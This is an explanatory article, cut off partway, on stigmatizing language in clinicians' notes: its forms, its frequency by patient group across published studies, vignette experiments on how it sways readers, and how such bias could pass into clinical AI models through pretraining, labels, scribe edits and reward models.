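# Bias in AI models trained on clinicians' notes, and whether clinicians can oversee it

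## Clinical notes and how models learn from them

Indiana University's *Words Matter* (2023) quotes two sample notes about the same invented patient, a man in a sickle cell crisis. The medical facts are the same in both, but in one he "still has 10/10 pain" and in the other he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Only the second wording suggests that he might be exaggerating.

A language model learns by predicting text, so a model trained on notes that doubt the patient learns to predict doubt. Nothing in the training procedure separates the author's opinion from the patient's report. Some of the differences between neutral and doubting notes are slight. *Words Matter* (2018), an account from Johns Hopkins Medicine, whose researchers prepared the sample notes, pairs "He is in obvious distress" with "He appears to be in distress". In a blunter pair, the neutral note gives the patient's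 eight to ten pain crises a year and the opioids he typically needs for them. The other omits the number and adds a judgement, with "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED [emergency department] frequently".

Stigmatizing language is wording in a patient's record that casts doubt on, blames or demeans the patient. Some of it appears more often in notes about Black patients, so a model that learns the wording may also learn which patients clinicians tend to use it about. The usual safeguard is a reviewer who checks, edits or rates the model's output. In medicine the reviewer is normally a clinician, like the people who wrote the notes, and a reviewer who shares the attitude in those notes may see nothing to correct.

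### Who writes notes and who reads them

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes in a patient's electronic health record, alongside structured entries such as vital signs, test results and diagnosis codes. The kinds of note follow the occasions of care:

- The admission note, or "history and physical", gives the reason the patient came in, the medical and social history, the findings on examination and the first plan.
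- Progress notes follow the patient from day to day or visit to visit.
- Consultation notes hold the opinion of a specialist whom the treating team has called in.
- Procedure notes describe operations and other interventions.
- The discharge summary covers the whole stay and what should happen next.
- Imaging, laboratory and pathology reports include a written interpretation as well as the result.

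People other than doctors also write clinical notes. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) studied admission notes from a large academic medical center, where the writers included medical students, physician assistants, nurse practitioners, nurse midwives and nurse anesthetists. Many of the physicians were still in training. Software known as an ambient scribe now drafts some notes from the conversation in a consultation, and the clinician then edits and signs them.

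The main readers of clinical notes are other clinicians. Himmelstein and colleagues write that the record has become clinicians' primary means of communication within a hospital and, increasingly, between hospital systems. It may be the only source of information for a clinician meeting a patient for the first time. According to *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), notes also refresh the writer's memory, set out the diagnostic reasoning, justify the bill and give auditors material for judging the quality of care. None of these purposes requires a neutral description of the patient's character.

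Much of the text in a clinical note is copied from earlier notes. Clinicians spend many hours in the record, most of a patient's history does not change between visits, and the software lets them copy an earlier passage into a new note with a few clicks. They call this "copy-forward", and the overlong notes that result "note bloat". In focus groups that Vanka and colleagues held with patients and physicians, a resident gave the example of "polysubstance use disorder", a label that clinicians copy from note to note without specifying or clarifying it. A patient in the same study suspected that each author assumes the previous one checked. Copying also affects models trained on the notes, because unless developers remove duplicates, one clinician's remark pasted into twenty notes has the weight of twenty separate observations.

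### Patients' access to their notes

Until about fifteen years ago, clinicians rarely wrote notes with patients in mind as readers. In the United States, the law changed this on April 5, 2021, when rules under the 21st Century Cures Act took effect. ECRI's *Rule against Information Blocking Took Effect April 5, 2021* (2021) explains that the rules entitled patients to eight types of clinical note free of charge, including the history and physical and the pathology report. Providers must make these notes available immediately through a secure online portal, according to CRICO's *Cures Act*, a guidance page for clinicians.

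The duty now covers electronic health information more broadly. The American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking* lists two exclusions, psychotherapy notes and material for legal proceedings. A provider may also withhold information under any of nine exceptions, but must prove that one applies. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed to change these rules but postponed the changes when it finalized a wider regulation on health software in October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

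Patients can also request a copy of their records under an older law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act). The deadline for answering a request had been 30 days (Inside Privacy, *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates*). A final rule of November 2026 shortens it to 15 days and makes it free to transfer electronic records to a patient's own health app, according to Pennic (2026), *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

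Giving patients access to their notes lets them object to what is written, but it does little about notes that already exist. MIMIC-III is a database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering admissions from 2001 to 2012, that researchers have used for years to train clinical models. The clinicians who wrote its notes had little reason to expect that patients would read them.

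### How clinicians' judgement enters a model

Every training method needs a supervision signal, which is whatever developers train a model to match or use to score it. Clinicians can supply that signal in at least five ways, often without knowing it.

*Pretraining on notes.* Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a large amount of text and predicts each next word, or a word that the training program has hidden. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label them. If the model gave the author's word a probability p, the penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the total penalty. Where a clinician wrote "insisting", the model therefore gets a smaller penalty for giving that word a higher probability, whether or not the clinician was being fair.

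Hospitals and universities have built models this way for several years. *ClinicalMamba* (2024) lists among its forerunners NYUTron and GatorTron, which has versions with billions of parameters. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied ClinicLLM, a model trained only on the notes of one hospital system. A hospital can also start with a model that has already learned from general text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes two ways to adapt such a model, which are to continue pretraining it on clinical notes or to go straight to fine-tuning.

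*Fine-tuning on expert answers.* Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. An expert supplies the answer to each example, and the model learns to reproduce it. The answer may be a paragraph, such as a reply to a patient's question, or a single category. A label is a category or value used as the correct answer for a training example.

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, used labels of this kind. They took 1,015 short excerpts from the delivery notes of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, each centered on a word that might carry a judgement, such as "compliant". Three annotators with clinical expertise marked the excerpts as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of GatorTron on 60%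 of the excerpts and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The model learns from clinicians' judgement twice, first through the notes in GatorTron's pretraining and then through the annotators' labels. Because those labels define bias for the model, it would learn to treat a phrase as harmless if all three annotators found it harmless.

*Labels from recorded decisions.* Expert labels are expensive, but a hospital's records already contain millions of outcomes. A developer can train a model to predict something in the later part of a patient's record from the earlier part, using the later information as the label. A standard example is predicting from a discharge summary whether the patient will return to hospital. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) uses this example to illustrate how clinical models work.

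*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applies the idea to gpt-oss-120B, a large general model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. The researchers trained a small set of additional parameters on notes from MIMIC-III, using earlier notes as the context for a prediction and later notes as evidence of what had happened. The method is attractive because no one has to label anything by hand. But labels from a record can reflect a clinician's judgment. An opioid prescription or a diagnosis of drug dependence, unlike a death, is a decision that a clinician made about a patient, perhaps after reading the same doubting note that the model receives as input.

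*Edits to drafts.* When a clinician corrects a draft from an ambient scribe, there are two versions of the note, the software's and the one the clinician signed. A developer with permission to use both can train the model to produce the signed version, or to prefer it to the draft. Any text the clinician leaves unchanged counts as approved, even if the clinician was in a hurry and did not read it, so a lack of edits is hard to interpret. An edit can also introduce doubt that the draft did not contain, for instance by changing "has" to "claims to have".

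*Ratings and reward models.* Judging an answer is quicker than writing one, so developers show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developers then use the reward model to train the original model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model scores far more answers than the raters ever saw, and it will carry over whatever they preferred, whether that was the correct dose or a skeptical tone.

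General-purpose chatbots mostly lack the first of these sources, pretraining on hospital notes, because the notes are private and developers cannot collect them from the open web. Before the Mount Sinai annotators could begin, two people had to check every excerpt and remove details that might identify a patient. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* describes how developers pretrain general models on text scraped from a mixture of general sources, most of it not clinical.

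Clinicians' writing and judgments can still reach a chatbot in several ways. Its pretraining text includes public writing by and about doctors, some of which uses the same vocabulary as clinical notes. Its developer can hire clinicians to write answers and rate output. A hospital can adapt a general model to its own records, much as the gpt-oss-120B project did with MIMIC-III. And a clinician or patient can paste a hospital note into a chatbot that has never trained on one.

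### Random error and shared bias

Clinicians make mistakes in all of these roles, and the kind of mistake matters a great deal for a model that learns from them. Random errors differ from one clinician to the next and shrink when many judgements are averaged. Shared bias is an error in the same direction across clinicians, which averaging does not remove. Suppose a patient's true pain is 7 out of 10 and five nurses estimate it from a video.

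- Random error: the nurses answer 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each may be wrong, but the average is 7.
- Shared bias: the nurses first read that the patient is "narcotic dependent", and each takes off two points. They answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average is 5.

More nurses would help in the first case, but in the second they would only make the figure of 5 look more reliable, as long as they reacted to the note in the same way. Similarly, when a model trains on enough of the nurses' answers, the random errors tend to cancel, but the model learns the two-point error because every answer contains it.

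The error is easy to see in the example because the true value is given. A real patient's pain usually has no independent reference, meaning a measurement that does not depend on the judgement being checked. A developer would then have only the nurses' answers, and could not detect the bias from their spread, because the biased answers are exactly as close to one another as the unbiased ones.

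## Stigmatizing language in medical records: its forms and frequency

In the example of the five nurses, one phrase in a note lowered every estimate by two points. For real notes to mislead a model this way, clinicians would have to write such phrases often enough for the model to learn them, and more often about some patients than about others. Some researchers study this by reading a few hundred notes closely and sorting what they find. Others search millions of notes by computer for particular words. Close reading picks up subtler language, but it rarely covers enough notes to compare groups of patients reliably.

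### How researchers arrived at the categories

Several later studies start from the categories in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, by Park, Saha and colleagues (2021). The researchers drew 600 notes at random from the 10,550 that physicians at an internal medicine clinic wrote in 2017. The sample covered 138 physicians and 507 patients, 80% of whom were recorded as Black.

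Two of the researchers read the first 100 notes without any list of words or categories to look for. They copied out every passage that seemed to express a feeling about the patient, good or bad, and noted what the feeling was. The whole team, which included two physicians and a nurse-scientist, then grouped the passages by what they had in common. The two readers continued through the notes in batches of 100 while the team adjusted the groups. The team agreed on the groups after 500 notes, and the passages found in another 100 notes all fit them.

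The researchers identified five kinds of negative language: questioning the patient's credibility, disapproval, stereotyping by race or social class, portraying the patient as difficult, and stressing the physician's authority. They also identified six kinds of positive language, including compliments and explanations that reduce blame.

A method like this can find forms of language that nobody had thought to search for. The study cannot show how common they are elsewhere, because all the notes came from one clinic, and the paper does not compare Black patients with White patients. The researchers also had no independent measure of what the physicians felt. They inferred it from the text, and other readers might classify some passages differently.

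Murphy, Grajeda Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records*, began with the earlier categories and revised them while reading 1,022 primary care notes, half of them about patients with a serious mental illness such as schizophrenia. Their final list has a broad category for frustration and disapproval but none for stereotyping. It adds a category for statements that a patient did not follow a treatment plan, with no reason given.

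### The main forms

*Doubt.* The plainest way to express doubt is with a verb. One physician in the sample that Park and colleagues read wrote, "He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him", where "says" would have done. "Insists", "supposedly" and "apparently" have a similar effect. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) separates doubt about a patient's sincerity from doubt about competence, meaning the ability to give a reliable account. The usual phrase for doubt about competence is "poor historian", where the historian is the patient recounting the medical history. Other writers have suggested that the phrase sometimes hides the fact that the clinician took a poor history.

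A clinician can also convey doubt without using doubting words, by placing the patient's account beside an observation that contradicts it. Georges, Courtepatte and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*, read the hospital records of 25 patients with gunshot or stab wounds and 25 with injuries from car crashes. A clinician wrote that one patient with a violent injury "states he cannot lift his right arm", then added that the patient had used both arms to pull himself up in bed that day. Clinicians used "apparently" and "claims" to introduce the accounts of the gunshot and stabbing patients more often than those of the crash patients.

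*Scare quotes.* In "She takes albuterol for 'chronic bronchitis'", another example from Park and colleagues, the quotation marks suggest that the patient is wrong about having chronic bronchitis. But clinicians also quote patients simply to record what they said, so quotation marks alone are weak evidence that a clinician doubts the patient.

*Hearsay.* A clinician can write "she has a headache" or "she says she has a headache". Linguists call "she says" an evidential because it gives the source of the information. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about documentation, suggests that students compare a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". This form is the hardest to interpret because a clinician cannot observe a headache, so "she says" is accurate, but it can also be a way to avoid committing to her account.

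*Blame.* Park and colleagues did not object to a plain statement that a patient had not been taking his blood pressure medication, but they classified "Unfortunately she had neglected to refill her blood pressure medication" as disapproval. The same kind of fact can be described favorably when the note gives a reason, as in "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated". Murphy and colleagues found frustration in smaller signs, such as the word "again" or a switch to capital letters for "SMOKING CESSATION".

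*Demeaning description* includes labels such as "drug-seeking" and "frequent flyer", and remarks such as "this seems to pacify him". *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it maligning the patient's character. The crudest labels are now rare in formal notes. In 48,651 admission notes, Himmelstein and colleagues counted 145 uses of "combative", eight of "belligerent" and none of "junkie".

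Some physicians stereotyped patients by quoting their dialect or grammar where it added nothing medical. One wrote that a bandage had got "a li'l wet", and another gave the reason for a visit as "I stay tired", a phrase from African American Vernacular English. A later reader can infer the patient's race or class from quotations like these, even if the note doesn't state it. A model could do the same, using the quotations as a proxy for race or class.

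Phrases that assert the clinician's authority, such as "I have instructed her to", present the patient as someone who takes orders. Park and colleagues contrast them with "we discussed" and "he would rather".

These forms often occur together. "He claimed it was from 'fluid in my knee'" has both a doubting verb and scare quotes.

### Differences between groups of patients

Most of the large studies report odds ratios. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. An adjusted ratio estimates the difference between patients who are alike in the other respects the researchers recorded, such as age and insurance.

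Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, found one of the widest gaps. They studied 40,113 history and physical notes about 18,459 patients at an academic medical center in Chicago from January 2019 to October 2020. With help from an expert panel, they chose fifteen descriptors, including "agitated", "refuse" and "compliant" (or "non-compliant"). Because many of these words also have innocent uses, as in "non-compliant balloon", a piece of equipment, the researchers sorted 6,818 sentences by hand as negative, positive or out of context, and trained a model to sort the rest.

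In the study, 8.2% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. Based on the study's counts, this included about 11% of Black patients and 4% of White patients. After adjustment, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 1.99 to 3.24. Insurance and marital status also had large effects. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had 2.66 times the odds of those with private insurance, and unmarried patients had 2.12 times the odds of married ones.

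A clinician might have good reason to write "agitated" or "aggressive" about a patient with psychiatric symptoms, so the researchers repeated the analysis without patients diagnosed with delirium, substance use or other mental and behavioral conditions. The ratio for Black patients rose to 2.88.

Himmelstein and colleagues found a smaller gap in admission notes from a Massachusetts hospital in 2018. They took their word lists from published guidance on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain. Stigmatizing language appeared in 2.5% of notes, and the probability that a note contained it was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, a relative increase of about 27%. The gap was wider among patients with diabetes (2.1 points) and substance use disorder (2.2 points), after the researchers allowed for the severity of those conditions.

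The researchers also estimated that almost none of the variation came from differences between the clinicians who wrote the notes. This suggests that the wording was not limited to a few clinicians whose notes a developer could leave out. Physicians with more years of training used slightly less stigmatizing language.

Beach and colleagues studied far more notes but looked only for terms about credibility. Their data were 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote between 2016 and 2023 on about 1.5 million patients of a mid-Atlantic health system. The terms about sincerity were "claims", "insists", "adamant", drug or narcotic "seeking", "malingering" (faking illness) and "secondary gain" (a hidden benefit from being ill). The terms about competence were variants of "poor historian". A trained model classified each use in context, so that "he insists he has stopped drinking" counted but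 "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not.

Only 0.82% of notes contained a term that undermined the patient's credibility. The unadjusted rate was 0.72% for White patients and 1.09% for Black patients. The adjusted odds ratio for Black patients relative to White patients was 1.29, so if a White patient's rate were 0.72%, an otherwise similar Black patient's would be about 0.93%. The table gives the adjusted odds for each group relative to White patients.

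| Language in the note | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any term undermining credibility | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Terms doubting sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Terms doubting competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Terms supporting credibility, such as "good historian" | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The three ratios of 0.95 and 0.99 are compatible with no difference. The overall figure for Hispanic patients combines two opposite results, since clinicians expressed less doubt about their honesty but more about their ability to give a history. Beach and colleagues suggest that language barriers among older patients may explain the second result. Asian patients fared better than White patients on most measures. The researchers wonder whether clinicians expected poor accounts from people they saw as foreign and so praised clear ones, but had no data to test this.

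Every group of doubting terms was more common in Black patients' notes than in all other patients' notes, except drug or narcotic "seeking", which was less common. The researchers suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the phrase. If so, counting only the most notorious terms could miss a bias that clinicians still express through "claims" and "insists".

*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of New York City's public hospitals, did not find the usual gap between Black and White patients. The study searched 15,006,940 notes from July 2022 to June 2023 for nine terms, including "combative", "hysterical", "unmotivated" and "difficult patient". At least one term appeared in the notes of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.5 for White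 patients and 1.2 for Black patients, apparently relative to Hispanic patients.

Illness and hardship were more strongly associated with flagged notes than race was in these hospitals. About 16% of patients who had experienced homelessness had a flagged note, as did 15% of those with an alcohol or drug use disorder. For patients with two or more chronic conditions, the adjusted odds ratio was 10.1. Part of this association may reflect the number of notes written about very sick patients. The listed adjustments include outpatient and emergency visits but not inpatient time, when flagged notes were most common.

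Other results are also mixed. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) found more stigmatizing labels for Black patients in intensive care notes. *Words Matter: The Prevalence of Stigmatizing Language in the EHR*, a conference abstract by Lee, Steinkamp and Airan-Javia, reported no significant difference by race in 67 million notes from Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The evidence therefore supports a racial gap for certain kinds of language in certain health systems, but not a single figure that a developer could apply to any collection of notes.

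### Why the estimates range from under 1% to over 60%

Published frequencies of stigmatizing language differ by a factor of about a hundred. Two of the highest come from psychiatry and addiction. Zolezzi, Elamin and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Words Matter*, found potentially stigmatizing language in 62.7% of 300 mental health notes from Qatar. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a study by Weiner and others of patients with substance use disorder, where the figure ranged from 42.8% to 59.1% depending on the type of note.

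| Study | Notes | What counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gogia and colleagues | All types, New York public hospitals | Nine terms, in any context | 0.6% of notes |
| Beach and colleagues | Four clinical fields | Credibility terms, judged in context | 0.82% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Hospital admission | Lists for diabetes, substance use and pain | 2.5% of notes |
| Sun and colleagues | History and physical | Fifteen descriptors, judged in context | 8.2% of patients |
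| Murphy and colleagues | Primary care, half with serious mental illness | Any negative passage, read by hand | 14.9% of notes |
| Weiner and others, cited by Chen and colleagues | Three note types, patients with substance use disorder | Stigmatizing terms | 42.8% to 59.1% of notes |
| Zolezzi and colleagues | Mental health, Qatar | Any negative passage, including disorder-first wording | 62.7% of notes |

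Differences in how studies define stigmatizing language are the largest source of variation in its reported frequency. A third of the notes from Qatar contained language that put the disorder before the person, such as "a schizophrenic patient" instead of "a patient with schizophrenia". Another third contained wording about treatment that the researchers considered inappropriate, such as "very poor compliance". Neither would have counted in the study by Beach and colleagues. The category closest to theirs, disapproval or doubt about credibility, applied to 18% of the Qatar notes.

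A single decision about what counts as stigmatizing can change the measured frequency considerably. Of the 152 notes that Murphy and colleagues marked as negative, 96 reported, without giving a reason, that a patient had not followed a treatment plan. Some of these were as plain as "She has not been taking her lantus" (a brand of insulin), which Park and colleagues would probably have called neutral. Without that category, between 56 and 81 notes would remain, and the frequency would fall from 14.9% to between 5.5% and 7.9%. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, 43% of 754 notes were stigmatizing if misgendering counted, and 33% if it did not.

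The measured rate also depends on which notes are studied. In New York the nine terms appeared in 1.0% of inpatient notes but only 0.1% of outpatient notes. Rates also differ by the writer's profession, though not consistently. Social workers, counselors and psychologists had the highest rate in New York, at 1.7%, but the researchers point out that these staff mostly see patients with behavioral health needs, so the rate may reflect the patients as much as the profession. In Qatar, only four of 20 notes by social workers contained negative language, compared with 76 of 111 by physicians.

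Whether a word is stigmatizing often depends on its context. *Identification and Analysis of Context-Specific Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, a conference abstract, examined 21 terms that researchers commonly cite as stigmatizing and found only five that were almost always so. A search that ignores context must either keep to such terms, as the New York researchers tried to do, or accept many false matches. In Himmelstein and colleagues' study, "failure", which was on their list for diabetes, appeared 25,899 times in the admission notes, and many of those uses must have been medical terms such as "heart failure". Even "refused" appeared 1,293 times. These totals are hard to reconcile with only 1,197 flagged notes unless most uses did not count, so the 2.5% figure is less certain than it looks.

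Chen and colleagues studied 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, 64% of which annotators had marked as stigmatizing. They attribute the difference from the 42.8% reported by Weiner and others to a broader vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that every sentence was selected because it contained a suspect word. The 64% is the share of these matches that were stigmatizing, so it cannot be compared with a share of all notes. More than a third of the matches were harmless. Annotators marked 72% of the sentences about Black patients as stigmatizing and 64% of those about White patients, so a plain word count might understate a racial gap.

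Finally, some studies count notes and others count patients. The New York hospitals had about 18 notes per patient. If each note had an independent 0.62% chance of containing one of the nine terms, the share of patients with at least one flagged note would be 1 − (1 − 0.0062)^18, or roughly 11%. The actual share was 3.1%, because the flagged notes were concentrated among relatively few patients, who averaged 3.6 each. Some patients have far more notes than others, and clinicians copy old text forward, so one harsh description may account for several flagged notes. Stigmatizing terms can therefore be rare overall but appear repeatedly in a particular patient's record.

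### What the wording shows about the writer

A count of stigmatizing words does not measure clinicians' attitudes, and some of those words record information that the next clinician needs. Murphy and colleagues classified one case as "questioning of the patient's credibility". A physician had prescribed 90 oxycodone tablets a month earlier. The patient said he took one a day, or perhaps two, but he had only four left, when even at two a day he should have had 30. The note does express disbelief, but it also describes a possible overdose risk or diversion of opioids, and a physician who left that out to be polite would risk the patient's safety.

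The same applies to "refused", the most frequent descriptor in the Chicago notes. Patients do refuse treatment, and clinicians have to record it. Beach and colleagues accept this, writing that they do not mean to forbid the expression of doubt and that one of their terms in a note does not show that its author was biased against that patient. Their argument is about the difference between groups. For "poor historian" they propose a more specific statement, such as "patient unable to provide a complete history", which gives the same information without the label.

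A difference between groups can have other causes, because the groups differ in illness and in where they receive care. In Beach and colleagues' data, 17.6% of the notes about Black patients came from emergency departments, compared with 9.5% of those about White patients. A diagnosis of substance use disorder accompanied 16.6% of the notes about Black patients and 9.3% of those about White patients. Adjusting for such factors reduced the odds ratio for Black patients from 1.55 to 1.46 and then to 1.29. For terms that express doubt about a patient's sincerity, it fell from 1.65 to 1.16, which removes about three quarters of the excess over 1. Since the recorded factors explain so much, unrecorded ones might explain some of the remaining difference.

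The ratio of 1.50 for "poor historian" and similar terms is harder to dismiss, since adjustment raised it slightly from 1.46. But the adjustments covered substance use disorder and severe mental illness, and did not include dementia, stroke or other conditions that can prevent a patient from giving a clear history. Sun and colleagues excluded patients with dementia for this reason. The sample of thirteen million notes makes the role of chance very small, but does not reduce the distortion from omitted factors.

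Adjustment can also remove differences that reflect bias. Sun and colleagues reported unadjusted figures because they were concerned that insurance and other illnesses partly result from unequal treatment. A diagnosis of substance use disorder raises a similar problem because it is a clinician's judgment. If clinicians give that diagnosis more readily to Black patients, adjusting for it counts part of their bias as a difference between patients.

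Sun and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not depend on prejudice in the individual writer. A patient may miss doses because the medicine costs too much or because past treatment has made them distrust doctors, and both problems are more common among Black Americans. A clinician who writes "noncompliant" about everyone who misses doses will therefore write it more often about Black patients. The word still implies that patients are to blame for something outside their control, but changing the clinician's attitude to race would not remove the difference. In the notes that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, both the neutral word "adherence" and the word "nonadherence" were more common for Black patients. This is consistent with clinicians discussing adherence more often with Black patients, because of either the patients' illnesses or the clinicians' expectations.

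Beach and colleagues argue that explicit terms of doubt matter even though they appear in fewer than 1% of notes. They call these terms "the tip of an iceberg" because their search left out scare quotes, hearsay phrasing and contradictory observations. They excluded quotes and hearsay deliberately because clinicians often use both without expressing doubt. Murphy and colleagues, who read notes by hand, provide some support for this argument. They found doubt about credibility in 1.8% of notes about patients without serious mental illness, roughly twice the frequency Beach and colleagues found with their word list. However, that figure rests on nine notes from one clinic.

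An undercount of doubt would not by itself mean that the racial gap is wider than it appears, because the hidden forms might be equally common for all patients. Some of the evidence on this comes from a 2021 study by Beach and others. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024), a review of nine early studies, reports that notes about Black patients in that study had higher odds of containing a quotation or a judgmental word, and also contained more hearsay phrasing. So the subtler forms follow the same pattern as the explicit ones, at least in internal medicine, though they are also the forms that most often have an innocent explanation.

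The evidence for some bias in the writing is strongest where several results agree. In Beach and colleagues' data, clinicians more often called Black patients "poor historians" and less often called them "good" ones. In Chicago, the gap remained after the researchers removed patients with psychiatric diagnoses. But none of these studies had an independent record of what happened in the consultation. A recording would show whether patients who "claim" in the notes had said anything different from those who "report". Ambient scribes now routinely process the audio of consultations, and *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compares their drafts with the notes that clinicians finalized.

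## How the wording of a note affects the clinicians who read it

Stigmatizing language could accompany worse care for two reasons. The clinician who wrote it may already think poorly of the patient and treat the patient accordingly, in which case the words only record an attitude. Or the words may influence clinicians who read them later. Researchers can rarely separate these explanations using hospital records, because patients whose notes contain such language also differ from other patients in their illnesses and circumstances. They can separate them with a vignette experiment, in which they write two versions of a note about one invented patient and randomly assign each clinician to read one.

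### The sickle cell experiment

Researchers at Johns Hopkins published an experiment of this kind in 2018, using the two notes about a man in a sickle cell crisis with "10/10 pain". Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) describes him as Mr. R, a 28-year-old with chronic hip pain who needs a wheelchair.

The researchers assembled the stigmatizing note from phrases in real records at the hospital where they ran the study, then wrote a matching neutral version. The two differ in about 20 places. For example, Mr. R "refuses" his oxygen mask in the stigmatizing note but "is not tolerating" it in the neutral one, which also replaces "narcotic" with "opioid". The stigmatizing note also includes medically irrelevant details, such as that he had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's and that his girlfriend had her shoes on the bed.

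The participants were 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialty training) in internal and emergency medicine, 54% of those invited. Survey software randomly assigned each of them to one version.

Only the residents, about 180 people, chose a treatment. They did so in two steps:

1. They read the admitting physician's part of the note and picked a first drug. The weakest option was ketorolac, which is not an opioid. Next came a dose of morphine or an equivalent dose of hydromorphone, and the strongest was four times that dose of hydromorphone.
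2. They read a nurse's entry from an hour later and decided what to do next. They could switch Mr. R to oral medication and discharge him, tell him it was too early for more opioids and offer ketorolac, repeat the dose, or increase it.

The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 2 to 7, where higher scores meant stronger treatment. All 413 participants also answered seven questions from an established scale of attitudes toward patients with sickle cell disease, which covers, for example, whether the patient exaggerates discomfort. Total scores could range from 7 to 35, where higher scores meant more positive attitudes.

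Readers of the neutral note gave Mr. R an average attitude score of 25.1, and readers of the stigmatizing note gave him 20.3. The gap of 4.8 points is about a sixth of the scale's range. It was 5.0 points among students and 4.3 among residents. The average treatment score was 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatizing one. A difference of that size would arise if six in ten residents had gone one step lower on one of the two questions. Chance alone would produce either gap less than once in a thousand experiments. (The abstract first carried different figures, which the researchers corrected in October 2018.)

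Both gaps are examples of shared bias, because random assignment spread the readers' own views of Mr. R about evenly across the two groups. The experiment cannot show which group chose the right dose, because Mr. R is invented and has no true level of pain to compare the doses with.

Some residents may also have prescribed less because the stigmatizing note leaves out how often Mr. R has pain crises. Few real notes contain 20 such cues, and a note whose only cue is the word "claims" would presumably have a weaker effect. The experiment was not designed to show which phrases mattered.

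*Beyond Words* reports that residents viewed Mr. R more negatively than students did, whichever note they had read. Each additional year of training was associated with a score about one point lower. This is surprising because physicians with more training used slightly less stigmatizing language in the Massachusetts admission notes. Perhaps physicians learn to avoid such language before their attitudes change, but neither study followed the same people over time.

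### One phrase at a time

Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, changed much less of the text. They gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a man with a drug problem. Half the versions called him "a substance abuser" and the others described him as "having a substance use disorder". The clinicians were not trainees, as their average age was 51 and 65% had doctorates.

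The clinicians rated their agreement with statements that formed three scales. Those who had read "substance abuser" agreed more with the statements about blame and punishment. Baxter (2021), in *Commonly Used Terminology and Its Contribution to Stigma*, quotes one of these statements: "He should be given some kind of jail sentence as a wakeup call". Kelly and Westerhoff found no difference on the other two scales, which covered whether the man was a threat to society and whether he was a victim who needed treatment. So the two words made experienced clinicians somewhat more punitive, but there is no sign that the clinicians thought him less in need of care.

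Baxter's own experiment, an undergraduate thesis, found no significant effect of the label among 302 members of the public. Average stigma on a five-point scale was 2.63 for "substance abuser" and 2.50 for "person with substance use disorder". With about a hundred people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and Baxter used different questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every disapproved word measurably affects every reader.

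### Treatment choices for opioid withdrawal

Clinicians' attitudes matter less to a patient than the treatment they choose, and only the sickle cell experiment had measured both. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested treatment decisions again, for a different illness, in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*. They randomly assigned 366 students from three Chicago-area medical schools to read a stigmatizing or a neutral account of a patient in opioid withdrawal, then asked two multiple-choice questions about what to do. Withdrawal suits this test better than pain does because some treatment plans are known to work better than others, so the researchers could score each answer by how effective the chosen plan would be.

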